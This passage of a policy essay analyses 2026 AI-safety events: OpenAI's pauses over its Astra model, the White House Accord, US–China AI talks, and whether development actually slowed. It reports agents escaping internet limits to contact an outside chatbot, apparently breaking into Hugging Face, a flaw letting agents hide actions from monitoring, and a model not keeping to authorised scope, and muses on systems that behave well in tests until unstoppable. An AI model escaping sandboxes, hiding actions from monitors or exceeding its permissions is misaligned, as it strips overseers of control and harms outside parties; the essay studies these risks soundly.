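A second reason for the pause was a model called Astra. On 7 August OpenAI had decided that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under the company's safety rules. Many Astra projects had to wait until they met stricter security standards. OpenAI also began to monitor far more of its models' work, and estimated that the monitoring took about a fifth as much computing power as the work itself. It wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

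Anthropic slowed down too. At the end of August, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, and two days later it began releasing the model with its advanced hacking abilities restricted. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around the limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run and then said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models.

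This second pause was broader but shorter. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI restarted the work on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents look for ways out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported further weaknesses from an earlier review, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the two organisations had not checked the repairs, according to The Straits Times.

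Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

### Employees and executives call for pacing

Pressure also came from inside the companies. Employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which called for international tools to slow AI down. Signing didn't require them to quit, but it put them publicly at odds with how fast their employers were working.

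Jacob Coxon gave up more when he resigned from Anthropic. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, so he lost shares he would have earned by staying. His resignation is good evidence that he believed the warning, but one departure doesn't slow a large company.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed only to letting in evaluators, the one step it could take alone. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right".

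Not every company agreed. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg suggested an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security. If every company delayed its models when its own tests showed a need, an agreement would be less necessary. But each company would still be judging its own safety, and could lose customers to rivals during a delay.

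Outside evaluators could provide the kind of transparency that Fudenberg and Koh recommend. But Anthropic and OpenAI did not promise to slow down if the evaluators found that the companies were racing.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six companies. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI, and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman.

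The title is misleading because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general, including systems already on sale. An executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to use the new term wherever the law allows, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- technical controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
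- an internal team that checks these controls
- an independent auditor or evaluator from outside
- a committee of its board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The summer's incidents clearly influenced the accord. Its text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), has companies ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which almost describes what had happened at Hugging Face. Most of the other measures were familiar, since companies already tested their own models and several already worked with outside evaluators. Kingdon would expect roughly this pattern.

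The Accord is voluntary and sets no limit on speed. It doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, so a company's chosen auditor may apply standards the company helped write. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". On the same day, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

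Still, the government that had campaigned in Paris against AI regulation now had its name on a document about audits and alignment. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress passed such laws, the companies would find it harder to object to requirements they had already called critical.

### Washington and Beijing begin to talk

Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in Washington in late September. The White House announced regular talks about AI's risks and benefits and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It did not explain which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

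This was a change of tone for Bessent in particular. Earlier that month he had said that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026)). In Roussel and colleagues' model, anyone with that belief should race. By 10 November Bessent was telling an audience in New York that the two countries had to manage shared risks while they competed.

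He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared test methods could eventually help each side judge what the other has built. But *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

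Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Bessent said that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, and that this had nothing to do with the competition for supremacy (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Xi and President Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen agreement covers more, but neither side has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

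Trump's statements that week are hard to reconcile. In Shenzhen he called AI "almost completely good" and said the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" it, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). A day later he told reporters in Washington that the technology "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what these would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

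Xi did not offer to slow down either. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported that he told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). But his main proposals in 2026 were to share open-source AI and to help developing countries build their own AI abilities. These would spread AI more widely, and a future limit would be harder to enforce if more countries had capable developers.

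Meanwhile, the United States and China kept competing over computer chips. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Disputes over chips remained unresolved after the meeting, and the leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

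### How much development slowed

The table applies the earlier test of a changed decision to these steps.

| Step in 2026 | Statements | Rules | Spending on precaution | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos, April | Anthropic calls it too dangerous for the public | Company restricts access | Some lost revenue | Development continues |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Employees ask for international tools to slow AI | None | None | No direct effect |
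| OpenAI's first pause, August | Company says safety must stay ahead | Stricter internal security | More monitoring, costly repairs | Some training stops for two weeks, largest run waits until 28 August |
| Anthropic's pause, August | Company reports its own failures | Stricter internal security | Security and alignment work | Riskier training stops for several weeks |
| Coxon's resignation, September | Warns of extinction | None | Gives up his own shares | No direct effect |
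| Amodei's essay, September | Two company heads call for pacing | Promises to admit evaluators | Cost of evaluators | No commitment |
| OpenAI's second pause, September | Company admits a new escape | Tighter internet limits | Agents search for flaws | Most advanced training stops for 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | None beyond the product decision | None | Lost sales | October release cancelled |
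| White House Accord, September | Signatories call controls critical | Voluntary audits | Cost of audits | No limit |
| US–China talks, September to November | Both sides want human control | Incident channel, military principle | Little | No limit |

Only the companies' own decisions slowed AI development, and only slightly. OpenAI paused twice, for 25 days in total. Even if it had stopped all development on those days, it would have lost about 7 percent of a year's work, and much of its work continued. By comparison, a firm that develops at half the maximum speed in Fudenberg and Koh's model loses 50 percent.

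The rest of the industry kept working during OpenAI's 11-day pause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon. The pause may therefore have made OpenAI's research safer while barely changing when the first superintelligence arrives, if one ever does.

This count leaves out some delays. Stricter security slows every later experiment, and computing power used to monitor one model can't be used to train another. But some of the work will speed up development later, because agents that stay within their instructions are more useful to customers, and a developer that trusts its safeguards can run larger experiments.

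Measures taken for other reasons may slow AI more than any of these steps. By September, state legislators were restricting new data centres at a record pace because residents objected to noise, water use and higher electricity bills. In the November midterm elections, voters from both parties showed that they opposed unlimited building. American chip controls are intended to hold back China. Neither the data centre restrictions nor the chip controls are evidence that anyone decided to delay superintelligence out of fear of extinction.

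### Why they acted

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI was responding to a security failure. Its agents had attacked another company, so it had to find out what had gone wrong and stop it happening again. Any software firm whose product broke into another company's systems would do the same, whether or not it was worried about superintelligence. OpenAI also had legal reasons to act. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the break-in, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, though Axios reported that the commission's inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the break-in.

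The form of the pauses fits this explanation. OpenAI mainly paused work in which models could use tools or reach the internet, and it restarted that work after closing the gaps. In its August announcement, it discussed alignment at length but did not mention extinction.

If security was the main motive, the pauses are weak evidence of how companies would treat a danger they share with everyone. Another break-in would largely hurt OpenAI itself, through lawsuits, lost customers and stricter regulation, so it could not leave the problem to its rivals. Extinction would harm everyone, so each company may be tempted to free ride on the precautions of others.

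But fear of losing control probably played some part. OpenAI kept its largest run on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models were aligned, which was more than it needed to do to repair its network. The company also said that its new measures were part of a broader tightening as models became more capable, and not simply a reaction to the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had an obvious reason to say this, since planning ahead looks better than reacting to a failure. Yet it had tightened its rules for Astra because of what the model might be able to do, before Astra had caused any known harm. Coxon and many of the employees who signed the statement gave existential risk as their reason.

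The warnings of 2023 to 2025 also shaped the response. OpenAI had written a Critical category into its safety rules in 2023, long before it had a model that might belong there. METR and Redwood already existed and knew how to investigate such an incident. Without this preparation, the break-in might have led only to a software patch and an apology.

However, the governments passed over strict proposals that were just as ready as the ones they adopted. A treaty to halt superintelligence and a plan for a verified slowdown had both been published, but the US government chose voluntary audits and talks. The measures that succeeded were those that burdened the participants least, as had happened with earlier technologies.

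Domestic politics may also have contributed to Trump's shift in November. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, outages disrupted banks, national security systems and hundreds of millions of Microsoft users, and a halt to air travel affected more than 18,000 flights. Security experts thought companies had probably caused the outages by rushing to fix software flaws, which AI tools now make easier to find. The government's top intelligence official said they were separate failures linked to maintenance and technical changes, not an attack (The Times of Israel's *White House cyber director fired after national tech outages* (2026)). Trump's party had also just lost both chambers of Congress.

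Those outages affected far more people than the break-in did, so they may have done more to focus public attention on AI. If so, the public could come to see AI mainly as a threat to flights and bank accounts. Governments can reduce that threat with better maintenance and slower software updates, without slowing the development of superintelligence.

### Whether a slowdown protects the leaders

Some critics think calls for pacing serve the companies that make them. If everybody agrees to move slowly, the leading company's rivals have less chance to catch up. A rich company can also afford audits, evaluators and constant monitoring more easily than a small one can. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

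This criticism is stronger against agreements than against the pauses of 2026. A company that pauses alone risks its lead by giving competitors time to catch up. But rules that applied to everyone could protect the leading companies, as the critics fear, particularly if those companies wrote them. The signatories of the Accord will meet to set safety standards for their own systems, and smaller developers have not been promised a part in those meetings.

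A rule can benefit a large company and still reduce a real danger. Governments could reduce that advantage by applying the strictest rules only to the largest training runs, which small companies can't afford anyway, and by having a public body choose the auditors. Critics who think the danger is imaginary would still object, because they consider any compliance costs a waste.

Companies also have a commercial interest in racing. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the story of a race with China may misrepresent what China is doing, and quotes one critic who asks "who and what agendas does rivalry serve?" Companies that want light regulation and public support have good reason to repeat that story. Who profits from a claim is therefore no basis for choosing between pacing and racing, because companies profit from both.

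### If the first great harm is the last

The most serious objection to relying on focusing events is that a superintelligence might kill everyone without first causing a smaller disaster as a warning. Smaller accidents can help only if governments respond before one kills everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that each serious loss of control has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and that governments impose a real limit only after people have survived five. The chance of surviving all five is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59 percent. If governments act after the first, the chance of surviving until then is 90 percent. The risk from each accident would probably also rise as systems became more capable.

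The incidents of 2026 were much less dangerous than an existential catastrophe, and they fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology. Failures appeared while they were still small, outsiders investigated them and companies improved their defences.

Yet it was Hugging Face that disclosed the attack, and OpenAI took another four days to find that its own agents had probably carried it out. A more capable system might leave fewer traces. The repairs were also designed for systems that try to escape while people can still stop them. They would be less useful against a system that behaved well in every test until people could no longer stop it.

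It is too early to say how far governments will go. The Shenzhen summit came only four months after the break-in. Congress took seventeen months to pass a law after the Exxon Valdez spill, and the first voluntary halt to nuclear testing came nearly five years after the Bravo test. Such delays may be normal in politics, but they would be too long if superintelligence were only a few years away.

Developers can act before damage occurs by deciding in advance which test results will make them stop. OpenAI came close to doing this with Astra, when it halted many projects because the model might be rated Critical. It began releasing the model less than four weeks later.
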